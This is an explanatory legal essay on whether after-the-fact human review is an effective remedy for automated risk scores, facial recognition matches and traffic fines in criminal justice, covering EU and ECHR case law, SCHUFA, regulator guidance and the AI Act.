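# Human review after the fact as a remedy for automated decisions in criminal justice

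## What is an automated decision in criminal justice, and when does a human review it?

Police forces, prosecutors, probation services and courts use software to estimate how likely a person is to offend, to identify people, and to detect offences as they happen. An automated decision is a decision about a person that such software makes, or that a human makes based largely on its output. The definition includes human decisions because, in court, a judge usually signs the order after reading the software's score.

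A mistake in an automated criminal justice decision can deprive someone of their liberty, and legislators have often responded by promising that a human can intervene. In the European Union, this promise is in Article 11 of Directive 2016/680, the Law Enforcement Directive, which governs how police and criminal justice authorities process personal data. Article 11 bans decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have an adverse legal effect on someone, unless a law authorises them and gives that person at least a right to human intervention. Much of this intervention is ex post, meaning that a human reviewer looks at the output after the software has produced it, or at the decision after it has taken effect. Lasagni and Contissa (2020), in *When it is (also) algorithms and AI that decide on criminal matters*, concluded that in criminal cases ex post intervention is not, at least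 on its own, an effective remedy, which is a procedure that can in practice stop a violation of rights or give adequate redress for it.

### Predictions, matches and recorded events

Van Brakel, in *Legal, Ethical, and Social Issues of AI and Law Enforcement in Europe*, mentions police software for number-plate detection, facial recognition, passenger profiling and the detection of money laundering. She also divides predictive policing into predictive mapping, which forecasts where crime will occur, and predictive identification, which is meant to identify likely offenders or victims. Predictive mapping directs patrols to a street but produces no output about a particular person, so it falls outside the definition of an automated decision, even if police then stop the people who live on that street more often.

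Outputs about particular people are predictions, matches or recorded events. An invented example of each shows how data usually leads to a decision.

Some American counties use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a prediction tool, in decisions about release before trial. A 22-year-old arrested there for shoplifting might have another charge pending, one earlier conviction for a misdemeanour (a minor offence), and one missed court hearing in the past two years. *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the organisation that helps courts use the tool, prints the full points tables. For the chance of a new arrest, he would get 2 points for being under 23, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed hearing. The total of 7 converts to a score of 5 on a scale from 1 to 6. If he had been 23 with the same record, he would have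 scored 4. For the chance that he misses court, he would get 4 points, which convert to a score of 4. He would also get 2 points for violence, below the 4 needed for a "violence flag". A local policy then pairs these scores with suggested conditions of release, and a judge decides. No evidence available on the day of the hearing can show whether he will be arrested again.

A match works differently. A shop camera films a theft, and police run a still from the footage through facial recognition software. The software reduces the face to a set of measurements, compares them with those of photographs that police already hold, and returns a list of candidates in order of similarity. An officer looks at the first name on the list, finds the likeness convincing, and detectives make an arrest. The claim behind this arrest is that two images show the same person, and it is already true or false when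 the officer reads the list. An alibi or a fingerprint may settle it. Border police do something similar when they compare a passenger's name and date of birth with a list of wanted people. (If they compare the passenger's record with a profile of suspicious travel, the output is closer to a prediction.)

The recorded event is the simplest of the three. A roadside camera measures a car at 68 km/h where the limit is 50, software reads the number plate, a database supplies the name of the registered keeper, and a fine goes out by post. No human may have looked at the fine before it was sent. But the event is over, there is a photograph of it, and anyone who doubts the fine can ask whether the software misread the plate, whether the camera had passed its last test, or who was driving.

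Matches and recorded events are checkable outputs because a reviewer can compare them with a fact that exists at the time of review. A risk score is a number or category that expresses the estimated chance of a future event, such as an arrest. A reviewer may be able to check the data behind the score and whether it was added up correctly, but not whether the person will be arrested.

### How three tools arrive at a risk score

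COMPAS is the best known of these tools, and several American states use it. The company Northpointe, now Equivant, developed it. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer its questionnaire when the jail books them in, as Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, described. The software multiplies each item by a weight and adds up the results. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) gives the sum for violent reoffending, which in slightly tidier notation is:

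score = − w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × problems with work and education + w₅ × history of non-compliance

The software then ranks this sum against a norm group of other offenders, which the agency chooses, and reports a decile from 1 to 10. In the guide's example, a 51-year-old man with five arrests for violent or weapons offences, the first at age 33, is in decile 3, which counts as low. If he were 25 and first arrested at 16, with an otherwise identical history, he would be in decile 8, which counts as high.

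The PSA uses nine factors, which cover age, the current charge, the criminal record and past appearances in court. APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment* traces them to an analysis of about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions. The points for each factor are fixed and public, as in the shoplifting case. Although a clerk could do the sum in a minute, APPR (2022) forbids staff to calculate the scores by hand, to avoid human error. Instead, the *PSA Scoring App* calculates the scores, attaches the local release conditions and prepares the report.

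OxRec, which researchers at Oxford University developed on Swedish data, has been in use at the Dutch probation service since 2018, according to the parliamentary answers in Struijs and Van Bruggen (2026), *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*. A probation officer answers 13 multiple-choice questions on such things as age, previous offences, education and health. The tool weights and combines the answers into percentages: the chance of any new offence, and of a violent one, within one year and within two. It also labels the two-year figures. The cut-offs appear in the Dutch Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*: for reoffending of any kind, medium risk begins at 30% and high risk at 50%, while for violent reoffending the same labels begin at 10% and 30%. (The Dutch version ran for years with swapped formulas, as Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's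 *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026) revealed.)

The PSA, OxRec and COMPAS all add up weighted answers. In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues use OxRec as their example when they ask where traditional statistics ends and artificial intelligence begins. Outsiders can look up the PSA's points. OxRec's developers have published its coefficients and formula, according to *Towards a More Evidence-Based Risk Assessment*, an article on its use in the Netherlands. But the COMPAS guide shows the tool's weights only as the letter w, and Lasagni and Contissa attribute the lack of further detail to the company's intellectual property rights.

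COMPAS, the PSA and OxRec express risk in different ways, and a judge could easily mix them up. A COMPAS decile ranks a person against a norm group. Someone in decile 4 looks riskier than about 30% of the group and less risky than about 60% of it, but if the group is very violent, a low decile need not mean a low risk of violence. A PSA score is a band of points, and OxRec gives a probability. All three describe how people with similar characteristics have behaved. Northpointe writes in its COMPAS guide that the scales identify "groups of high-risk offenders - not a particular high-risk individual".

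### Where a human can act

People make many decisions before a system is used. For example, someone decided that a 30% chance of violent reoffending counts as high and a 30% chance of reoffending of any kind as medium. The Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which the Durham police in England developed with the University of Cambridge, sorts people into high, moderate and low risk. Lasagni and Contissa report that its design favours false positives, so it is more likely to rate a low-risk person as high-risk than the reverse. Choices like these affect every case, and an official reviewing a single case cannot undo them.

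The next opportunity for human review comes when the tool produces its output. A judge in a county that uses the PSA has the scores and may also have the police report and both sides' arguments. Northpointe expects staff to disagree with COMPAS's computed risk in about 10% of cases, and its guide encourages them to override the tool's result when they disagree and record why. Dutch probation officers compare OxRec's estimate with their own judgement, consult colleagues and then write their advice. According to the Algorithm Register, there is "always meaningful human intervention" when officers use the tool. The advice goes to the suspect or convict, the prosecutor and the judge, with the OxRec result in an appendix, so the judge reviews the officer's opinion as well as OxRec's estimate.

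Later, the affected person may ask the authority that made the decision to review it. The motorist writes that his car was in a garage that afternoon, and the man under arrest for the theft asks the police to compare his face with the footage again. The last stage is an appeal to a court, where a judge reviews the decision. If the shoplifter stays in jail because of his scores, a higher court may have to decide whether that was right.

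A fresh review by the authority and an appeal are both plainly ex post, while work done before deployment is not. Review by the official who receives the output is harder to classify. It is ex post under the definition because the output already exists, but no decision has yet affected anyone, so the official can prevent a wrong but has none to repair. Much of the research on human oversight concerns this stage, while lawyers who speak of a remedy usually mean review at the later stages.

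### The argument that later review is not enough

Lasagni and Contissa examine how much the right to human intervention in Article 11 helps a defendant. They intend their argument to apply even when nobody complains of discrimination or secrecy.

1. The line between full and partial automation blurs. Article 11 covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing. The Article 29 Working Party, at the time the EU's advisory body on data protection, took the view that a decision is no longer solely automated if a human reviews the outcome and takes other factors into account. Lasagni and Contissa find this logical and appealing, but think that in practice people can hardly tell the two apart.

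2. Reviewers cannot follow the system's reasoning. Artificial intelligence does not yet explain itself in terms that people understand, and developers often build it precisely to see things in ways that people cannot. Lasagni and Contissa add that humans reportedly forecast less well than mathematical models do, which makes the reviewer's own estimate a doubtful yardstick.

3. Few objective criteria exist for checking whether an assessment is accurate. They say this of human assessments too. A judge who refuses an alternative to prison on the strength of "experience" or intuition may give reasons, but the reasons seldom contain much that anyone could verify.

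4. Review therefore shrinks to trusting or distrusting the system. The comparison here is with a doctor who uses a diagnostic program. The doctor will catch an obvious error, but beyond that can only rely on the program or not, especially when time is short. Lasagni and Contissa expect judges to face much the same choice, although judges usually have more time. This is a claim about how people behave, and the support for it is the analogy with medicine. They offer no observations of judges reviewing scores.

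5. Later human intervention alone is therefore not an effective remedy. The defendant can get a human to look at the decision, but has at best a remote chance of contesting its merits. On this view, Article 11 states a principle, that authorities should not hand over their power to decide entirely, without being able to bring that about.

The conclusion is about human review used alone. Lasagni and Contissa keep a role for human judges and propose additional safeguards, including certification in advance and a second automated assessment on appeal. They wrote mainly about tools that predict what individuals will do, and largely had machine learning in mind, where software builds its own model from data.

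The steps could fail separately and in different places. A defence lawyer with the PSA's points table can follow the arithmetic from the record to the score, though this may not be true of more complex systems. A reviewer can check a speeding allegation against the photograph, but has nothing similar to check a forecast of reoffending against. Researchers can observe officials and judges to find out whether they do more than trust or distrust the software.

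## What makes a legal remedy effective?

Whether later human review falls short depends on how much the law requires of a remedy, and the law is vague about this. Lasagni and Contissa call the right to an effective remedy one of the most important and least defined parts of due process. In 1984 two judges of the European Court of Human Rights described the article containing this right as the "darkest" provision of the European Convention on Human Rights. EU directives on criminal procedure and data protection repeat the right but do not specify how a remedy must work. Lawyers therefore infer its meaning from judgments, hardly any of which concern software.

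### Article 13 and Article 47

The Convention binds the member states of the Council of Europe, and the Court in Strasbourg hears complaints against them. Article 13 gives anyone who suffers a violation of a Convention right "an effective remedy before a national authority", even if a public official committed the violation. People should be able to get relief in their own country before they turn to the Court. Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives a parallel guarantee for rights under EU law. Selanec (2024), in *Effective Remedy in the ECHR protection system and the EU legal order*, compares the two texts. The Charter guarantees a remedy before "a tribunal" instead of "a national authority".

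EU law thus requires a remedy before a court. The EU's Court of Justice already required this before the Charter took effect, in judgments that Lasagni and Contissa trace back to 1986. Under the Convention, the authority can also be an ombudsman, a government minister or a parliamentary commission, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), which the Court's Registry prepared and which does not bind the judges. But the Court then looks at how independent this body is and what it can do. In *Khan v. the United Kingdom* (2000), it rejected the Police Complaints Authority because a chief constable decided whether to refer complaints to it, and a government minister had a large role in appointing and paying its members. On Lasagni and Contissa's stricter reading, a non-judicial body must be as independent and impartial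 as Article 6, the right to a fair trial, requires.

*Silver and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1983), a case about prisoners' letters, held that a minister was not independent enough to review a complaint that his own instructions on censorship were invalid, because he would be judge in his own cause. He could, however, review a complaint that someone had misapplied them. The same distinction seems sensible for software. A police force that chose a tool could presumably deal with a complaint that an officer typed in the wrong date of birth, but it is badly placed to judge a complaint that the tool itself is unsound.

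### Prevention or redress

The basic test comes from *Kudła v. Poland*, which the Court decided in 2000. Kudła had serious depression and spent much of his criminal trial in custody. After an appeal court quashed his first conviction in February 1996, more than a year passed before the retrial began, and the trial court then postponed it by several more months. He complained about the delay and about the lack of any remedy for it in Polish law.

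The Polish government admitted that no specific remedy for delay existed, but said Kudła could have raised the delay when he appealed against his detention, or written to the president of the court or the Minister of Justice. They might have put the case under supervision, and a slow judge might have faced disciplinary sanctions. The Court held that a remedy must prevent or redress the violation in practice as well as in law. The government could not explain how these steps would have sped up the trial or compensated Kudła, and it gave no example of anyone they had helped. The Court found a violation of Article 13 by sixteen votes to one.

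Judge Casadevall, who dissented, feared that the remedy would do more harm than the problem it was meant to fix. A national court might declare a trial too slow and even award money, but he would not call that effective while the trial dragged on. His worry is a fair one about redress in general, since compensation can leave the original wrong in place.

A remedy can be effective under Article 13 even if the person who uses it loses, and several procedures that are inadequate on their own may be enough together. The article does not guarantee a way to challenge the law itself, so someone whose real objection is to a statute directing judges to consider risk scores may get no help from it. But if an applicant argues that an existing remedy does not work, the European Court of Human Rights requires the government to produce evidence that it does, such as decisions in similar cases, so a state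 that relied on human review could not simply cite the statute that provides for it.

### Punishments, bail and police attention

The standard is higher for punishments. According to Lasagni and Contissa, the courts in Strasbourg and Luxembourg both require full judicial review of decisions that impose a punitive measure, which means that at least one authority must be able to rule on the facts as well as the law. They cite *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984) and *Menarini Diagnostics v. Italy* (2011), among other judgments. The motorist with the speeding fine says his car was in a garage, so a court that could rule only on the law would be of little use to him. It could decide, for example, whether the authority may send out fines that no human has looked at, but not whether his car was on that road.

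Refusing someone bail or deciding to monitor them is not officially a punishment, and the rule on full review, as Lasagni and Contissa state it, does not cover such measures. Other rules do, and they tend to require less as the measure becomes lighter.

Bail is the easier case because Article 5(4) of the Convention separately entitles anyone in detention to have a court decide speedily whether the detention is lawful. The Court has also required judicial review of other measures with grave effects. In *Ramirez Sanchez v. France* (2006), it found a breach of Article 13 because a prisoner kept in solitary confinement for eight years could not challenge the grounds for this before a judicial body.

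Even an authority that is not a court must examine the merits of a complaint. *Hasan and Chaush v. Bulgaria* (2000) concerned a government decree that changed the leadership of the country's Muslim community. The Bulgarian Supreme Court checked only whether the right body had issued the decree and left everything else to the government's discretion. The European Court of Human Rights did not accept this as an effective remedy. By analogy, an official who confirms only that staff ran an approved tool on the right person has not reviewed the score.

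Protection is weakest against police attention. The person may never find out about it, and for secret surveillance the European Court of Human Rights requires only a remedy that is "as effective as can be". A visible measure, such as a stop in the street, may be over in minutes, but that should not defeat a complaint. In *Camenzind v. Switzerland* (1997), the Swiss Federal Court had refused to consider a complaint about a house search because the search was finished, and the European Court held that this left Camenzind without an effective remedy. The EU Charter offers stronger protection, at least on paper. If the police breach a right under EU data protection law, Article 47 requires a remedy before a court, however minor the measure.

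### False information in American sentencing

American courts reach some of the same results through the constitutional guarantee of due process. In *Townsend v. Burke* (1948), the US Supreme Court held that a judge had violated due process by sentencing a man who had no lawyer on the basis of materially untrue assumptions about his criminal record.

*Constitutional Dimensions of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Brenner, Suk Gersen and colleagues, 2020) describes *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge sentenced Gardner to death after reading a presentence report with a confidential part. Neither Gardner nor his lawyer had access to that part, so they could not contest its accuracy, and the Supreme Court found a violation of due process. The problem in Townsend's case was that the information was false, whereas Gardner had no chance to find out whether the confidential information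 was accurate.

Federal courts have had a procedure for this since 1974, when Congress required them to disclose presentence reports. Until then, most had held that the trial judge could choose whether to show the report to the defendant. A probation officer writes it, and it covers the defendant's criminal record, finances and circumstances, together with the range of sentences that the federal guidelines recommend. The defendant can object to any of this, and the judge has to deal with the disputed facts at sentencing. Brenner and colleagues want courts to devise similar rules for risk scores, so that a defendant could challenge the calculation as well as the facts that went into it. (In *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, the Wisconsin Supreme Court thought it enough that the defendant could check the facts.)

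### Five conditions

A procedure for correcting a decision about a person is effective if it meets all five conditions below. The list combines the European and American rules. No court or treaty sets it out, and some of the conditions have firmer legal support than others.

1. The person can get the relevant information. This is the lesson of *Gardner*. In Europe, the Court held in *Csüllög v. Hungary* (2011) that a remedy is not effective unless the person has at least the minimum conditions for challenging the decision.

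2. There is a standard by which someone can show an error. No judgment discussed here says so in these words. The condition follows from the duty to examine the merits of a complaint, and from the American practice of ruling on disputed facts, because a reviewer can do neither without some idea of what would make the decision wrong.

3. The reviewer is competent and independent. *Khan* and *Silver* cover independence. Competence means legal power to hear the complaint, but it also means knowing enough to judge it. In *Aydın v. Turkey* (1997), a woman alleged that a state official had raped her in custody. The Court held that doctors with particular competence in such cases should have examined her, and that the prosecutor should not have been able to limit what they looked for.

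4. The reviewer can change the outcome. In *Chahal v. the United Kingdom* (1996), a panel reviewed the deportation of a terrorism suspect but could only advise the minister, who was free to ignore it. The Court found this inadequate, partly for that reason. The authorities must also carry out a decision in the person's favour, or winning is worth nothing.

5. The review comes in time. In *Kadiķis v. Latvia (no. 2)* (2006), a man was in prison for fifteen days, and the authority that handled complaints had fifteen or thirty days to reply.

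Review after the fact can meet the fifth condition. In *M.S. v. Sweden* (1997), one public authority had passed a woman's medical records to another without her consent. The Court accepted that being able to sue or seek a prosecution afterwards was enough, since the disclosure was limited and the second authority also had to keep the records confidential. It reached the opposite conclusion in *Bączkowski and Others v. Poland* (2007), where the organisers of public events could obtain a judgment on a ban only after the planned date had passed. Whether later review is enough depends on whether it can still help the person. It cannot help someone who has already been deported to a country where they risk torture, so the Court requires the authorities to delay deportation until the review is over.

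The second condition is the most open to dispute. The European Court of Human Rights has held that even feeble prospects of success do not make a remedy ineffective, so a state could argue that Article 13 guarantees only a hearing. But having feeble prospects because the evidence is against you is different from having none because nobody can say what would count as a mistake, so no evidence could help. The Court's case law leaves room for this distinction, since applicants must try a remedy that they merely doubt, but not one that is obviously futile. Still, a good deal of ordinary judging, including the forecasts that judges make from experience, would also fail a strict version of the condition, and no court has gone that far.

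### A wrong criminal record

An ordinary clerical mistake illustrates the five conditions. Suppose two men named Thomas Reed were born on the same day, and a clerk enters one man's burglary conviction in the other's file. The man whose file is now wrong has just pleaded guilty to fraud in an American federal court. A probation officer copies the burglary into his presentence report, which raises the recommended sentence.

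Reed receives the report before the hearing and sees a burglary conviction from a city where he has never lived. His lawyer objects and asks for the burglary file, which contains the burglar's fingerprints. They don't match Reed's. The prints settle whether he is the man the other court convicted, because anyone who compares them will get the same answer. The judge needs no special training to follow the expert's comparison, and she had no part in the clerk's mistake. She finds that the conviction belongs to someone else, works out the recommended range without it, and passes a shorter sentence than she otherwise would have, so Reed spends no time in prison because of the error.

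Reed's remedy could easily have failed. If the burglary had been in a confidential part of the report, he would not have known to ask for the fingerprints, and they would have stayed in the archive. If a panel had considered his objection but could only advise the judge, he might have proved his point and still served the extra time. And if the mistake had come to light eight months after he should have gone home, a court could have released him at once but could have offered him only money for those eight months.

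The same correction works when a risk assessment tool uses the record. The young man arrested for shoplifting received 1 of his 7 PSA points for an earlier conviction. If that conviction belonged to someone else with the same name, his lawyer could prove it with the same kind of evidence, and the total would fall to 6.

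## What does the law require when a human must intervene?

Reed's lawyer relied on rules that apply to any disputed fact at a federal sentencing. EU law has a special rule for decisions made by software, Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive. The rule is a few lines long, so how much it helps a defendant depends on how courts interpret a handful of phrases.

Article 11 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016) allows the decisions it covers only if a law authorises them and guarantees "at least the right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller". Such guarantees are common. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 41 policies from around the world, and twelve of those that restrict solely automated decisions expressly let people request human review afterwards.

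### Article 11 phrase by phrase

Article 11 applies only to decisions "based solely on" automated processing. If a speeding fine goes out before anyone has looked at it, the decision is solely automated. The decision to detain the young shoplifter probably would not be, even if his case arose in Europe, because a judge makes the final decision. The article does not specify how much a human has to do before a decision stops being solely automated.

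The decision must also have an "adverse legal effect" on the person or significantly affect them. A fine or a refusal of bail clearly has an adverse legal effect. Releasing a suspect because of his low score does not harm him, so the article does not cover that decision, even if the victim has good reason to object. Police attention is harder to classify. Being listed as a facial recognition candidate changes nothing for a man until an officer acts on it, but months of monitoring might well affect him significantly.

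The requirement that the decision be "authorised by" law is stricter than its equivalent in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs most processing of personal data outside criminal justice. Article 22 of the GDPR also permits solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Article 11 has neither exception, which seems right, since a suspect at a police station is in a poor position to refuse. A police force therefore needs legislation before it can fully automate such decisions. That legislation must contain safeguards, but Article 11 names only one and lets each country choose the rest.

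The article provides for the safeguard of human intervention "on the part of the controller", the body that decides why and how the data are processed. If a police force runs the system, the reviewer can be one of its own employees. The article does not require the reviewer to be senior to the employee who acted on the output, or even to be a different person. This is a problem mainly for people who object to the tool itself, because *Silver*, the case about prisoners' letters, suggests that the force is not independent enough to judge its own decision to use the tool.

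Article 11 also does not specify whether the reviewer must be able to reverse the decision, or how soon they must answer. The right to human intervention therefore does not guarantee a power of reversal or a deadline, though a state may have to provide both anyway because Article 47 of the Charter requires a remedy before a court for breaches of EU law.

Recital 38, in the Directive's preamble, mentions three safeguards that Article 11 does not: the chance to express a point of view, to obtain an explanation of the decision and to challenge it. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles of an EU law, but a recital cannot create a right on its own, so a national legislature could copy Article 11 word for word and leave all three out.

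### When a human only signs

Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) explain in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* that the GDPR provides for human involvement at two stages. A human may take part in making the decision, in which case it is not solely automated. Or the decision may be solely automated but lawful, and a human reviews it only if the affected person asks. Article 11 has the same structure.

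Suppose a police force uses software to choose people for regular monitoring, and nobody checks the choices. Article 11 requires a law that authorises this and gives everyone on the list a right to human intervention. The force then gives the list to an officer, who approves 200 names in an hour, or one every 18 seconds. If his approval counts as a human decision, Article 11 no longer applies. The force no longer needs the special law, and the people on the list lose their right under the article to have someone look again. They are probably worse off than before the officer was involved, because they have an 18-second check instead of a right to a proper review.

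European data protection authorities' guidelines on the GDPR state that a controller cannot escape the rule on solely automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement", and that oversight must be more than a token gesture. But *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) considers it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a decision. An officer's signature looks the same whether he spent 18 seconds or 20 minutes on the file. Lazcoz and de Hert add that the GDPR gives people no right to learn about, or to contact, the human whose involvement keeps a decision from being solely automated.

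EU law has restricted automated decisions since a 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR. According to Lazcoz and de Hert, authorities rarely enforced the directive's rule and controllers could easily get around it.

### The SCHUFA judgment

The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) made the rule harder to avoid in *SCHUFA* (Case C‑634/21, 2023). SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sends the score to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and the banks made the decisions.

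The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she took the commissioner to court. The administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

Article 22 applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability. No one disputed that software alone made the calculation. As for the effect, the court in Wiesbaden had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that the calculation is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the result.

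The CJEU looked for a human at the scoring stage, before the bank's refusal. Someone at the bank may well have read the application and signed the refusal, but by then SCHUFA's software had largely determined the outcome. The CJEU reasoned that if only the refusal counted as a decision, applicants could be left without an explanation. SCHUFA would not have to explain an automated decision because it had not made one, and the bank could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

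Where national law authorises an automated decision, the text of the GDPR requires only "suitable measures" to protect the person. In the same judgment, the CJEU used recital 71 to find that these must include at least the rights to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to challenge the decision. It did not list the explanation that the recital also mentions. A defendant's lawyer could ask a court to use recital 38 in the same way when interpreting Article 11. The state would presumably reply that the GDPR leaves the measures open in such cases, while Article 11 specifies a minimum that includes only human intervention.

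The judgment's reach depends on how people use a score. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a website about constitutional law, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it. If banks had often lent to people with low scores, the result might have been different.

### Does it apply to police and criminal courts?

No court appears to have extended *SCHUFA* to the Law Enforcement Directive yet. In March 2026, the CJEU decided *Comdribus*, a case under the Directive about fingerprinting and photographing suspects. But *CJEU Case C-371/24 / Judgment* (2026), a summary by FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, shows that the case was about Article 10, on sensitive data, not Article 11.

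There is a good argument for extending the *SCHUFA* ruling to Article 11, which also uses the words "based solely on automated processing, including profiling". The arrangement in *SCHUFA* also occurs in criminal justice. Dutch judges, for example, receive OxRec's estimate from the probation service. If a judge drew strongly on that estimate, the calculation itself might be the automated decision. The probation service would then need a law authorising the calculation, and the suspect could ask the service for human intervention, even though a probation officer and a judge had both been involved.

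The argument also has weaknesses. The CJEU was partly concerned that the woman could not otherwise have used her GDPR right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Directive's right of access contains no such clause, so this part of the reasoning doesn't apply to it. The probation officer also adds his own judgement, while SCHUFA simply sent its score to the bank.

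It would also be hard to establish that judges draw strongly on a score. If a court detains 19 of every 20 suspects whom the software rates as high-risk, the judges may be relying on the scores, or they may be responding to the long criminal records that raised many of those scores. To show that the court relies on the software, a lawyer would need to know what the judges would have done without it. The banks in *SCHUFA* behaved in much the same way, but their practice was easier to interpret because the court in Wiesbaden had already found that the score normally determined the outcome.

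The CJEU has set stricter rules in other cases closer to policing. Biltgen (2024), a judge at the CJEU, discusses these cases alongside *SCHUFA* in *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law*, but does not claim that *SCHUFA* applies to the police.

In 2006, the CJEU ruled against Spain for turning away two Algerian men married to Spanish women. Spanish authorities had refused them entry because Germany had entered alerts about them, without reasons, in a shared border database. The court held that Spain broke EU free movement law by acting on the alerts without first checking whether the men posed a genuine and sufficiently serious threat. It did not need to decide whether the refusals were solely automated.

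*Ligue des droits humains* (2022) concerned airline passenger data, which police compare with databases and set criteria to find terrorists and serious criminals. About five in six of the people the automated comparison flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false positives. The CJEU therefore required a human to review each match individually before it went to the police. Reviewers must follow clear rules, their work must be recorded, and their conclusion takes priority over the software's. The CJEU also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review. Two years earlier, in *La Quadrature du Net*, it had required a human to re-examine the results of automated analysis of phone and internet data before authorities take any measure against someone.

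In both cases, the human has to act before the person suffers any harm from the match, so a right to ask for a review afterwards would not have been enough. These judgments interpret other EU laws, so they do not settle what Article 11 requires for a risk score, but they make it harder to argue that the Charter can require no more than review on request.

### What regulators count as meaningful

Whether human involvement keeps a decision from being solely automated depends on what the person actually does, and regulators have recently tried to describe this in more detail. In March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) for consultation and planned a revised version for later that year. The document expressly covers Article 11. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's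 own institutions, followed in September with *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). Neither document is binding on courts, and the EDPS says its paper offers no legal interpretation.

The AP wants reviewers to consider all the relevant facts, including those the software did not have. It gives the example of an empty address field, which may lead software to the wrong conclusion if the person's address is secret for their protection. A reviewer who has only the information the software had, and cannot ask for more, may not be contributing enough to make the decision a human one. But the AP does not think more human judgement is always better, since people have biases too.

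The EDPS adopts four conditions from earlier research by Sterz and colleagues. The system must let reviewers intervene, and reviewers must have enough information to judge its output, be free to override it, and intend to do the job properly. The last two conditions depend heavily on the employer. A probation officer may have an override button, but she will hesitate to use it if her manager questions every override and never questions her agreement with the tool. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS proposes a "presumption of automation by default", under which the organisation treats the system as though it made the decisions alone. This is close to the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, although the EDPS offers it as good practice rather than as a rule of law.

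In May 2026 these ideas became a list of practical questions in the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. It asks, among other things, whether:

- the job description says that reviewers may override the system
- there is a limit on how many cases a reviewer handles per shift
- two people independently check decisions with legal effects
- the organisation records and analyses every override
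- reviewers sometimes have to decide without the system's help
- managers test reviewers by adding deliberate errors

An auditor could answer most of these questions from rotas, manuals and logs. The officer with 200 names an hour would fail on workload alone, and a defence lawyer could point this out without proving what he was thinking. But the EDPS says the checklist is a self-assessment tool and was not designed to test compliance with the law. It also warns that a system that needs frequent human correction isn't ready for use.

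Even a reviewer with plenty of time needs something to compare the output with. In another of the AP's examples, an interviewer thinks a job applicant lacks leadership qualities, but software has given him a 9 for leadership based on his cover letter. The interviewer begins to doubt herself because a number seems easier to defend than an impression. A judge who disagrees with a risk score is in a similar position. For tasks without a clear right answer, the EDPS wants organisations to give reviewers criteria for a good decision, but it does not explain what these would be for a prediction of reoffending.

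The guidance is also less useful for review after the decision. The AP considers its advice relevant to that stage but did not write it for that purpose, and the EDPS focuses on the time before an output takes effect, when a reviewer can still prevent harm. Regulators have therefore said much more about the human involvement that takes a decision outside Article 11 than about the human intervention that the article guarantees.

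### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a duty of oversight and a ban on AI systems that predict, based solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality, whether someone will commit a crime. The ban, in Article 5(1)(d), has applied since February 2025. *A Typology of Automated Law Enforcement Systems Under EU Law* explains that a system may still support a human's assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts linked to the crime.

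Police may not, for example, use AI to pick out a man as a future burglar because of his age, his neighbourhood and his debts. If they have found his fingerprints on a broken window, software may help them assess whether he took part in that burglary. A tool that predicts reoffending does not fit neatly into either situation, because there may be solid evidence that the suspect stole something last week, but the score is about what he will do next year. The legislators evidently expected some of these tools to remain lawful, because the Act lists systems that assess the risk of reoffending as "high-risk" if they do not rely solely on profiling. Here "solely" refers to what the prediction is based on, while in Article 11 it refers to whether a human took part. Adding other information in the first case, or a human in the second, can therefore take a system outside the prohibition.

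Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to make effective human oversight possible while the systems are in use. The people who oversee them should be able to understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override their output. The organisation that uses a system must assign people with the competence and authority to do this. For some facial recognition matches, a second person must also confirm the result.

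These duties apply even if a human makes the final decision, so a police force cannot avoid them by having an officer sign off. But the duties fall on developers and users, and Article 14 does not give the person being scored a right to ask for a reviewer. Some police software is also outside the high-risk category, including programs that search large amounts of data for investigative leads. The European Commission's original proposal listed these programs as high-risk, but the final list does not include them.

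*Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues from *SCHUFA* that a decision that complies with Article 14 may still fall under the rules on automated decisions. The question in *SCHUFA* was what the final decision rested on, even if the responsible person had real power to decide otherwise. A probation service could train its staff, give them an override button and still produce automated decisions if judges nearly always did what the score suggested.

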